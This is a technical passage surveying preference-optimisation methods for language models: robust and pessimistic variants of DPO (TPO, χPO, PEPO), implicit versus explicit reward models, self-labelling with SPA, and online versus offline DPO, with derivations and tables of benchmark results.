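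The part that deals with labels has an exact solution. Let $m = \beta\rho$ be the scaled margin, so the DPO loss on a pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Reversing the label changes this to $\log(1+e^{m})$, which is larger by exactly $m$. Now suppose that up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the judgements on a pair might be reversed. If $m$ is positive, the worst case is that the full share is reversed. If $m$ is negative, the worst case is that none are. The worst-case loss is therefore

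$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \varepsilon \max(m, 0)$$

The second term is the margin penalty. For positive $m$, the slope of the loss is $\varepsilon - 1/(1+e^m)$. When $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and one half, the slope reaches zero at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Unlike DPO, TPO therefore has a finite target.

| Share of labels that may be wrong | Target $m^*$ | Target margin $\rho$ if $\beta = 0.1$ | Implied chance that the chosen answer wins |
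|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | No limit | No limit | 100% |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 80% |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 50% |

As the last column shows, the target means that if 5% of the labels may be wrong, the policy should give any label at most a 95% probability of being correct. IPO also has a finite target, but its pull back towards the target grows with the margin's distance from it. TPO's pull can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so TPO corrects an overlarge margin slowly.

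At each training step, the algorithm first changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, in the direction that most increases the loss. It limits this change to a small amount and leaves the answers as they are. It then gives more weight to groups with high losses, while keeping the mix of groups close to that of the training data. Finally, it updates the policy using the altered prompts and the new weights. On two H100 processors, the full method added about 15 minutes to training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, including about ten minutes for altering the prompts.

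Jian and Yang prove that the policy TPO learns from a finite dataset approaches the one it would learn from unlimited data. The bound on its parameter error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the smallest group, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The bounds for WDPO and KLDPO shrink at the same rate, whereas the comparable bound for DPO shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ and needs only four times as much data to halve. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close this difference. If the smallest group makes up 3% of 10,000 pairs, $n$ is only 300.

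### How demanding were the tests?

The main test of TPO used short social-media texts labelled by emotion. The model received the first four tokens of a text and wrote several completions. A reward model scored these mostly for fear and slightly for anger, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Jian and Yang then changed the test data by evening out the sizes of six groups that a clustering algorithm had found, swapping at most one word in each prompt for a synonym, and making anger count for more than fear. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly under all three changes. The worst-group score is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the six groups.

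| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.60 | 76.40 | 87.44 | 82.61 |
| Dr. DPO | 81.27 | 75.22 | 85.51 | 79.13 |
| WDPO | 84.21 | 78.76 | 86.71 | 81.16 |
| TPO, group part only | 82.06 | 76.11 | 87.54 | 82.90 |
| TPO | 85.25 | 79.94 | 88.31 | 83.19 |

With 3-billion-parameter models, TPO raised average accuracy from 76.92% to 80.08% for Qwen and from 83.43% to 88.66% for Llama. It had the best result in every column, but its lead over DPO on the Llama model was under one point, close to the variation between runs.

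These shifts are mild compared with open-ended use. The synonym list covered only six words, such as "happy" and "afraid". Changing the criterion from fear to anger lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy with DPO by only about four points, so the two criteria must usually have favoured the same answer. The test also measures only ranking accuracy, not the quality of what the model writes.

The results don't clearly show that each part of TPO protects against its own kind of shift. When only the judging criterion changed, the small Qwen model scored 85.02% with the prompt part alone and 83.28% with the label part alone. Perhaps altering the prompts mainly stops the model from overfitting to the training pairs, which would help with many kinds of shift.

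In a separate test, Jian and Yang reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels. When they chose the labels at random, rDPO, a method designed for random errors, did best. When they instead reversed the labels on the clearest pairs, Dr. DPO did well at low error rates and TPO did best at high ones.

Both teams also trained larger models on general requests and tested them on a public set of six benchmarks. The clearest gains were on IFEval, which tests precise instruction-following. The table shows each robust method's best score across its settings.

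| Model | DPO (Jian and Yang) | TPO | DPO (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues) | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 53.1 | 48 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.5 | 65.6 | 55 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 79.6 | 62 | 75 |

KLDPO's apparent 13-point gain on the largest model only brings it to the score that DPO achieved in the other study. Similarly, in mathematics, KLDPO raised the score from 3 to 24, but DPO scored 19.5 in the other study. The two teams used different prompts and training schedules, so a poorly tuned DPO run may account for much of KLDPO's gain. KLDPO also lowered the largest model's score on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, from 44 to 36 or less.

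TPO's gains are smaller, but it started from a stronger baseline. Its scores on the other five benchmarks changed little. When Jian and Yang compared the robust methods on the 1-billion-parameter model, Dr. DPO had the highest average over the six benchmarks (28.95), followed by TPO (28.77), DPO (28.30) and WDPO (28.00). They report repeated runs only for the emotion test, so these differences may be noise.

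### What reweighting cannot fix

TPO varies the prompts, labels and groups but leaves the answers fixed. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the steady and runaway policies have the same margin, so TPO's margin penalty is the same for both. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, both have a loss of 0.600. Giving the pair more weight, as KLDPO might, doesn't distinguish the two policies either.

The theory behind these methods has the same limitation, because the guarantees for WDPO, KLDPO and TPO assume that the data covers every direction in which answers can differ, even after the worst permitted change. The proofs rely on this assumption, but it excludes most of the coverage problem.

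### Penalising departures from the data

A pessimistic method judges an answer by the lowest quality that is plausible given the evidence. Suppose one answer has an estimated score of 1.0, give or take 0.1, based on many comparisons, and another has an estimated score of 1.1, give or take 2, based on very few. A method that compares only the estimates picks the second answer, while a pessimistic method picks the first.

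Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this into DPO by changing one function in the loss. For an answer, let $z = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed its probability. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log z$. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) uses

$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

and otherwise compares the chosen and rejected answers as DPO does, apart from a cap on the difference between their implicit rewards.

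The extra $z$ comes from adding a chi-squared divergence penalty to the KL penalty in the original reward problem. Apart from constants, the chi-squared divergence is the average of $z$ over the policy's own answers, whereas the KL divergence is the average of $\log z$. The chi-squared divergence therefore grows much faster when the policy makes a rare answer more likely. In the earlier coverage example, where an answer's probability rises from $10^{-20}$ to 1%, the chi-squared divergence is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ and the KL divergence is about 0.4.

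Huang and colleagues chose the chi-squared penalty because chi-squared divergence bounds the error of a reward estimate on another policy's answers. Suppose the estimate has an average squared error of $e^2$ on answers from the reference model. Its average error on the other policy's answers is then at most about $e\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between that policy and the reference model. If $e$ is 0.1 and the divergence is 3, the bound is 0.2. They also keep the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the DPO derivation.

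χPO makes large increases in probability much harder to justify. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and one answer's reward is one unit higher than that of an answer whose probability has not changed. In DPO, the better answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely as it was. In χPO, it becomes about nine times as likely.

The new loss also depends on the probabilities themselves, not just their ratio. In the example with A, B and C, the steady policy has a χPO loss of 0.521 and the runaway policy a loss of 0.580. A runaway policy can still match the steady policy's loss on the pair, for example by giving A 9%, B 0.25% and C the remainder. But it has to favour A over B by a much larger ratio than before.

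### What does χPO guarantee?

The main theorem compares χPO with any other policy $\pi^*$. With a suitable $\beta$, the average true reward of the learned policy falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most about

$$V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^*\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $R$ is the range of true rewards, $V$ limits the implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. $C^*$ measures how well the reference model's answers cover those of $\pi^*$. It is 1 if the two policies are the same and grows as $\pi^*$ favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The data does not have to cover the other policies, as it may have to for DPO.

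The guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the answers, that the policy class includes χPO's target policy, and that the prompts in use come from the same source as those in training, so it doesn't cover prompt shift. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^*$, which nobody knows in practice, and choosing $\beta$ without it gives a weaker bound. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 if rewards range over five units, so a developer can't use the formula to decide how many pairs to collect. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind when preferences don't follow a single hidden score and the aim is a policy that no other policy beats.

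A prompt with four possible answers illustrates the difference from DPO. The reference model gives an average answer, worth 0.5, half of the time, and a worthless answer most of the rest of the time. The other two answers each have a probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. One of them is excellent (worth 1) and the other is worthless. With 1,000 pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner can then only guess which one is excellent.

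Suppose it guesses wrong and $\beta$ is 0.05. By the paper's formulas, DPO gives the worthless rare answer 96% of its probability, while χPO gives it about 0.5% and gives the average answer over 99%. A larger $\beta$ would reduce DPO's error here, but would generally also stop it from learning enough. In a more elaborate example in the paper, DPO fails at every $\beta$.

Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss doesn't solve the problem in these examples, though Chen and colleagues found it useful in their experiments. Earlier proofs in its favour assume that the set of possible policies is convex (any average of two policies in the set is also in it), which isn't true for language models.

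### Using disagreement between models

χPO treats the reference model as a record of which answers the data contains. That fails when other models wrote the answers, as in UltraFeedback. The cautious method from Barla and colleagues, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation), replaces the record with disagreement between several models.

PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style model on each. To save memory, the models share a base model, and each adds only a small set of weights. The loss adds a small amount to the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so a smaller difference is enough to fit the label. For each prompt, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any model assigns to each answer, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The full formula also includes a correction term, which this description omits.

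| Answer | First model | Second model | Lower value | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The second model likes C, perhaps because of an accident in its share of the data. The first does not, so C stays unlikely.

Nobody can compute these values for every possible answer, but PEPO can sample from the combined policy without doing so. It draws an answer from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lower value divided by that model's probability. If the first model proposes B, PEPO accepts it one time in three. On average, it accepts 70% of proposals in this example. When the models disagree more, PEPO rejects more proposals and takes longer to answer. Barla and colleagues suggest that a system could answer "I do not know" after too many rejections. For their larger experiments,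 they used a faster approximation that applies the rule to each token.

The models trained on UltraFeedback, and a judge compared their AlpacaEval 2 answers with those of the model before preference tuning. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO's rose and then levelled off if it trained enough copies of the model, which meant three for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Training more than two copies of the 7-billion-parameter models made the results worse because each copy had less data. These are the win rates (%) after each method's best number of passes.

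| Base model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be chance. The comparison is also better evidence about open-ended requests than the emotion test, since the models wrote full answers to varied prompts. But each method's best stopping point was chosen using the same benchmark that supplied the scores, and a developer who cannot test on the requests that matter could not choose it that way.

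PEPO's guarantee covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and the number of preference pairs it requires grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of answers. A single prompt with $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers would require on the order of $10^{94}$ pairs. χPO's guarantee extends to large networks, but every known guarantee of this kind for a DPO-like method requires knowing how the answers were generated.

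The ensemble could also be confident and wrong. All its models share a base model and a training method, so they may make the same mistakes when they extrapolate. Taking the lowest probability protects against errors that the models don't share.

### What caution costs

The four-answer example also shows that pessimism lowers the reward when the learner would have guessed correctly. DPO earns an average reward of 0.98 if the learner guesses correctly and about 0.02 if it guesses wrong, while χPO earns about 0.5 either way. If the guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, the two methods have the same expected reward, but χPO's varies much less.

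The odds are probably worse for language models, because most text that the data does not cover would be a poor answer, so a policy that drifts towards it at random will usually get worse. The case for caution is weaker when both recorded answers are mediocre and the network's shared features move the policy towards a better one, because a pessimistic method limits that improvement along with the harmful drift.

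The limit can also be tight for long answers, since χPO applies it to the probability of the whole answer. If rewards range over one unit and $\beta$ is 0.1, its ideal policy can make an answer only about ten times as likely as the reference model does, a rise of about 2.4 in log-probability. For an answer of 300 tokens, that averages less than 0.01 per token. In the first worked example of DPO, the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 5, making it about 148 times as likely, which is well past this limit. Even reducing $\beta$ to 0.001 allows a rise of only about 7 in log-probability. The limit is a serious restriction if a much stronger model wrote the chosen answers and the reference model would almost never produce them.

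Robust training can reduce accuracy on familiar data. WDPO lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy from 86.87% to 84.87% when the emotion test matched the training data, but raised it by 1.6 points under the combined shift. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered accuracy in both cases. TPO didn't reduce accuracy on familiar data, but its results depended on a setting for the share of labels that might be wrong, and setting it too high reduced accuracy. The right radius depends on how much future requests will differ from the training data, which a developer can't measure in advance.

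A more practical drawback of PEPO is that its final policy is only a rule for combining several models, so there is no single set of weights to train further. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend it for the last stage of training, where they expect methods like DPO to usually come. In Olmo 3 and similar recipes, however, reinforcement learning follows DPO, so using PEPO there would first require a way to turn its ensemble into one model.

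## Can new answers be labelled without new human judgements?

Developers can use cautious losses to limit the harm from answers that nobody has compared, or they can compare more answers. Prompts are easy to find, since WildChat alone holds a million conversations, and a language model can write as many answers to them as a developer can pay for. Deciding which answers are better is harder. Karouzos and colleagues avoided this step by assuming that a much larger model's answers were better than the existing human ones, but that assumption doesn't help to rank two answers from the same model.

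### Two ways to score an answer

A model trained with DPO can already rank new answers by its implicit reward. The older alternative is an explicit reward model, which uses the same kind of network but adds a small final layer that turns the hidden embedding of the whole answer into a score:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the embedding and $u$ is a list of learned weights. Developers can train both kinds of reward on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so one might expect them to rank new answers equally well.

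Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds on one of three datasets (UltraFeedback, conversations from Chatbot Arena, or Anthropic's HH-RLHF), then measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. They did this with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

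| Training data | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

The explicit reward model and the implicit reward perform equally well on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model did better in over 90% of the comparisons, by about three percentage points on average and seven at most. Further tests with Gemma-2B separated the effect of new prompts (news articles instead of Reddit posts) from that of new responses (answers to UltraFeedback prompts written by Llama 3 models). The implicit reward did worse in both cases.

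One exception was Gemma-2B, whose implicit reward was slightly better on two other chat datasets after training on Chatbot Arena. Both kinds of reward lost ten points or more on unfamiliar data, which is a bigger problem than the three-point gap between them.

Those three points still matter to someone who wants to train on the labels. The implicit reward was right 63.5% of the time on unfamiliar data and the explicit one 66.3%. If the errors were random, Im and Li's rule for noisy labels would call for roughly 14 times as many pairs as with clean labels in the first case and 9 times in the second. (The test labels contain mistakes too, so the true error rates are probably lower.)

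### Why the implicit reward follows the wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against one explanation for the difference, which was that the implicit reward is harder to learn because its model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The paper uses a task where checking an answer is much easier than writing one: finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. With Pythia-1B, the implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit reward in 98.0%, even though the implicit reward's language model never wrote a valid route.

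Their explanation concerns how each reward changes during training. If the hidden embeddings stay fixed, a training step on one pair changes the explicit reward of a new answer $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$ in proportion to

$$h(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \cdot \big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)$$

The wording of the new answer matters only through its embedding. Embeddings tend to reflect meaning, so when the chosen answer gains, a paraphrase of it usually gains too.

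The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of an answer's exact tokens, and the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must add up to one. Making "agree" more likely therefore takes probability from other words that would fit there, including "concur". Making a rejected word less likely raises the probability of words that could replace it. A training step can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one and raise the reward of an answer that means the same as the rejected one.

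In the simplest case, with fixed embeddings and one-word answers, Razin's team prove that training changes the implicit reward by the same amount for every word missing from the training pairs, so its accuracy in ranking those words stays at 50%. Im and Li's guarantee for new prompts avoids this problem by assuming that the answers are the same words as in training.

An experiment with longer answers gave a more extreme result. The researchers wrote four ways of agreeing with a statement and four of disagreeing, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. That is far below chance, which means training had led it to score the wrong paraphrase higher.

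The differences were smaller with realistic data, and one was reversed. The next table gives average accuracy in per cent for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
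| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward does badly when the wording changes, but after chat training it beat the explicit reward by ten points on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not determine why. The reversal is not well established, because Lin's team found the opposite for Gemma-2B. After training on UltraFeedback, the model's explicit reward scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of a public benchmark, compared with 71.7% for its implicit reward.

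The two studies' results also differ on familiar chat data, where Lin's team found almost no gap and Razin's team found a gap of ten points. Lin's team tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and $\beta$ on that same dataset, so the implicit reward may be more sensitive to its settings.

The results on wording seem the most relevant to labelling new answers to ordinary chat prompts. These answers have similar content to the training pairs but different wording, which favours an explicit reward model.

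### Growing a seed of 2,000 pairs

One method got good results using a model as its own judge, although the evidence so far counts against doing so. *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts with 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, 3.3% of the dataset. It keeps only the prompts from the rest and divides them into batches of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 for three rounds of training.

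Training starts from an SFT version of Mistral-7B. Three passes of DPO over the 2,000 seed pairs produce the first policy.

**Write new answers.** The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in the next batch, with a limit of 300 tokens.

To label new answers, SPA marks as chosen the one whose log-probability has risen more since SFT, which is the one with the higher implicit reward. Suppose the SFT model gave two answers log-probabilities of −90 and −70, and the current policy gives them −84 and −68. The first has gained 6 and the second 2, so SPA labels the first as chosen, even though the policy is far more likely to write the second.

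Another pass of DPO on the new pairs produces the policy that generates and labels the next batch. This pass uses the previous round's policy as the reference model, whereas the labelling step always uses the original SFT model for comparison.

The labelling rule worked best when it used the SFT model as the reference. In a test that changed only the second round's labelling rule, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 15.1% with the SFT model as reference, 13.7% with the previous round's policy as reference, and 12.8% when the rule chose the more probable answer without a reference.

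SPA also tries to limit the damage from wrong labels. During training it finds the 10% of pairs on which the policy is least confident about the label, and softens the loss on those pairs to

$$-\,0.9 \log \sigma(\beta\rho) \;-\; 0.1 \log \sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

This loss, like TPO's, has a finite target: a scaled margin of about 2.2. Every margin starts at zero, so confidence means little at first, and SPA waits until a fifth of the training steps have passed before using it.

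The policy in training starts from the model that assigned the labels, so it is likely to share that model's mistakes. SPA therefore measures confidence with an exaggerated version of the policy, meant to imitate a model that has trained for longer. For each token, it takes the change in the model's raw score since the start of the round and increases that change by half in round one, a quarter in round two and an eighth in round three. If a token's score has gone from 1 to 2, the first-round estimate uses 2.5. This needs no extra computation.

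| Training | Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | None | 7.6 | 4.7 | 6.34 |
| DPO | 2,000 seed pairs | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.81 |
| DPO (Zephyr) | All of UltraFeedback | 11.8 | 10.0 | 6.87 |
| Three rounds of DPO | The SFT model, trained on the seed pairs to act as a judge | 9.3 | 9.2 | 6.67 |
| Three rounds of DPO | PairRM, a reward model trained on about 500,000 pairs | 11.9 | 9.5 | 6.98 |
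| SPA | 2,000 seed pairs, then its own implicit reward | 15.4 | 21.1 | 6.94 |

SPA did better on AlpacaEval 2 than a model trained on labels for the whole UltraFeedback dataset. This doesn't show that SPA's labels were better, because SPA also had much less response shift. It trained mostly on its own answers, whereas the answers in UltraFeedback were written by other models.

The noise handling contributed little. Without it, the length-controlled win rate was 14.4%, one point lower. With different sets of 2,000 seed pairs, the score after two rounds ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%, so a one-point difference could be chance.

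Newer models also gained much less from SPA. Compared with DPO on the seed data alone, SPA raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.2% to 25.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 27.7% to 28.8% for Phi-3-14B. Llama's raw win rate rose by more than nine points, which suggests that most of that gain came from longer answers.

Self-labelling gets more out of each outside judgement, but adding more seed labels still improved SPA's score. After two rounds, SPA scored 10.4% with 0.8% of the labels, 12.4% with 1.7%, 16.2% with 3.3% and 18.5% with 10%.

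### How mistakes compound

When a model labels its own answers, the seed pairs are the only outside evidence about what people want. Every later label depends on what the model learned from those pairs, including anything it learned incorrectly.

Suppose the SFT model opens half of its answers with a compliment to the user, which makes no difference to their quality. Seed training accidentally gives complimentary answers a margin of 1 over plain ones, so the policy now compliments the user 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit reward of a complimentary answer is only 0.1 higher, which amounts to a 52.5% preference. But SPA labels the answer with the higher implicit reward as preferred, however small the lead, so the complimentary answer wins every time if two answers are otherwise equal. Suppose the next round of DPO adds 2 to the margin. No outside judge has favoured compliments,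 but the policy now opens 95% of its answers with one, and its implicit reward favours them three times as strongly as before.

Unlike random labelling errors, a consistent bias does not cancel out. SPA's noise handling is unlikely to detect it, because the model grows more confident in the bias with each round. Exaggerating the model's changes also amplifies the bias.

SPA's answers grew longer at each stage of training, from an average of 901 characters after SFT to 1,802 after DPO on the seed, 2,150 after the first round of self-labelling and 2,749 after the second. In the third round, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 19.9% to 21.1%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. Kim, Lee and colleagues tried subtracting a length penalty from the implicit reward. This reduced the average length after two rounds to 2,448 characters, but it also reduced the length-controlled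 win rate to 14.5%. Such a penalty also works only for a bias the developer already knows about. On MT-Bench, SPA improved most skills but hardly changed coding and made mathematics worse.

A separate reward model does not grow more biased in this way, because its weights stay fixed. However, the policy may move towards answers that the reward model was not trained on and scores too highly. Kim, Lee and colleagues think this is why PairRM fell behind SPA after the first round, since SPA's labeller changes along with the answers.

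Lin and colleagues got the opposite result in a similar experiment. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward on all of UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B with new prompts. In each round the policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and the labeller picked the best and the worst. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit labeller and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

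Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Lin's implicit labeller stayed fixed, while SPA's changed every round. Lin's two labellers also learned from the same pairs, while PairRM learned mostly from other datasets. Summaries and HH-RLHF conversations made up about two thirds of PairRM's training data. A fairer test of SPA would compare it with an explicit reward model trained on the same 2,000 pairs.

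### Letting the current policy write the answers

SPA and Lin's experiment are both forms of iterative DPO, which repeats a cycle of generating answers, labelling them and training on them. In the general version that Kim, Bai and colleagues describe, each round takes the latest policy as the new reference model, trains on the current pairs, and uses the trained model to produce the next pairs.

Methods differ in how often they refresh the model that generates the answers. Let $s$ be the number of training steps between refreshes. In offline DPO, $s$ is infinite because a model fixed before training generates all the answers. Iterative DPO usually refreshes the model after a full pass through a set of prompts. Semi-online DPO refreshes it more often, perhaps every ten steps. In online DPO, $s = 1$, so the latest policy generates every answer.

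Zhao and colleagues call training on-policy when it uses answers written by the model being trained, and off-policy when the answers come from another source. This distinction is separate from when the answers are written. Offline training can therefore begin on-policy, if the starting model wrote the answers, but it becomes less on-policy with every step.

Refreshing can help in the earlier example with answers A, B and C, where a runaway policy gave the unjudged answer C 90% of its probability. Offline DPO can't detect this. But if that policy writes eight new answers to the prompt, there is a 57% chance that they include C and either A or B. A labeller can then compare them. If C is nonsense and the labeller recognises this, the next round of training makes C less likely.

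### How much do new answers help?

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled comparison of the two approaches, run at Google DeepMind. Both versions used the IPO loss and began with the same preference pairs. The offline version trained the policy directly on the pairs. The online version trained a preference model on them, then used it to label answers from the current policy, so it had no extra human information.

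The experiments used T5 models, an older Google family, and four public datasets covering summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate preference model stood in for human judges and compared the trained models' answers with those of a fixed baseline. Both online and offline training over-optimised, but online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was clear for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for chat and harmlessness. The offline results included many settings and the online results only one, so better tuning does not explain the online advantage.

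Tang's team found no convincing evidence that broader coverage or better answers in the data could explain the difference on their own, and larger models did not remove it. The offline policies were better at telling the chosen answer from the rejected one, but wrote worse answers. The only data change that reliably helped offline training was using answers close to what the starting policy would write.

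Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, made the comparison with a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For every version of DPO, they took 1,000 WildChat prompts and used a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to pick the best and worst of several answers to each. The offline answers came from the starting model itself, so the versions differed only in how often the researchers updated the model that wrote the answers. They also ran GRPO with the same reward model.

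| Training | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 22 to 30 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and by 12 on Arena-Hard, far more than chance could produce. Refreshing every five or ten steps worked about as well as refreshing every step on AlpacaEval, but refreshing every ten steps was clearly worse on Arena-Hard. Online DPO and GRPO scored similarly, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the loss.

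The results in mathematics followed the same pattern, with smaller differences. A program checked each final answer, so no reward model was involved. Accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, was 47.4% before training, 53.7% after offline DPO and 58.7% after online DPO. Refreshing only every 100 steps gave 58.9%. Learning a judge's preferences therefore can't fully explain the advantage of new answers.

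The chat experiment probably overstates what a developer would lose by staying offline. One pass through the 1,000 prompts takes 32 steps, so a 1,500-step run goes through them almost 47 times. Online training gets better answers to learn from on every pass, while offline training reuses answers at the starting model's level. A developer with tens of thousands of prompts would usually make only one or two passes.

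### New answers, new prompts or a better labeller?

Lanchantin and colleagues held the prompts and the labeller constant, so their gain comes from the answers. Offline DPO on the starting model's own answers still produced nearly half of the total improvement on AlpacaEval 2. A single batch of the model's own answers may therefore help considerably.

How much new answers help depends on the labeller, and with a poor one they can be hardly better than no new answers. In Lin's experiment, two rounds of new answers added only one point with the implicit reward and almost four with the explicit one, so most of the larger gain came from the choice of labeller. In SPA's experiment, the final score ranged from 9.3% to 15.4% depending on the labeller.

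Neither experiment shows how much the new prompts contributed, because both introduced new prompts and new answers together. Online training reduces response shift, but it doesn't protect skills that the training prompts don't cover. When Lanchantin's team ran online DPO on chat prompts alone, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together gave 57.3% on Math500 and raised Arena-Hard from 27.8 to 57.1, more than chat prompts alone had done. When the team trained on one kind after the other, chat followed by mathematics gave 54.7% on Math500, and the reverse order gave 33.3%.

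### The case for staying offline

Offline training needs less computing power than online training. Lanchantin's team used 32 H200 processors to train the model and at least eight more to generate answers. For SPA, a round with 10,000 prompts took five to six hours on four smaller processors, with only one or two of those hours spent on training. Semi-online training is somewhat more efficient than fully online training, because many machines can generate answers in parallel between refreshes. Its results on AlpacaEval and in mathematics suggest that fully online training is often unnecessary.

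Offline training can also be easier to control. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO runs often diverged suddenly, although changing one optimiser setting reduced this problem, and that refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable for chat. In mathematics, answers sometimes became very short and less accurate unless the team also updated the reference model. The policy's choice of words narrowed sharply in every online and semi-online run. They did not detect this offline, but it may have happened there too, because they measured it on answers from the starting model. Offline DPO can also be unstable, and its results varied considerably between starting points in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments.

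The argument about flawed judges is only partly right. Offline datasets often already contain a flawed judge's opinions, and UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4. But the mistakes in a fixed dataset don't change, so a developer can look for them before training. During online training, the policy keeps producing new answers, and training reinforces any that the judge overrates. Answers grew longer in Lanchantin's online chat runs because the reward model favoured length. The team dealt with this by using a length-corrected reward to choose among saved versions of the model, which again assumes that someone knows what the bias is.

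Offline pairs can also include a stronger model's answers to prompts the policy always gets wrong, an advantage the comparisons above mostly leave out. In Lanchantin's mathematics runs, around half of the problems in a typical batch produced no pair because the sampled answers were either all right or all wrong. Developers can combine offline pairs with newly sampled answers, and MetaAPO, a method discussed later, learns where new answers are worth generating.

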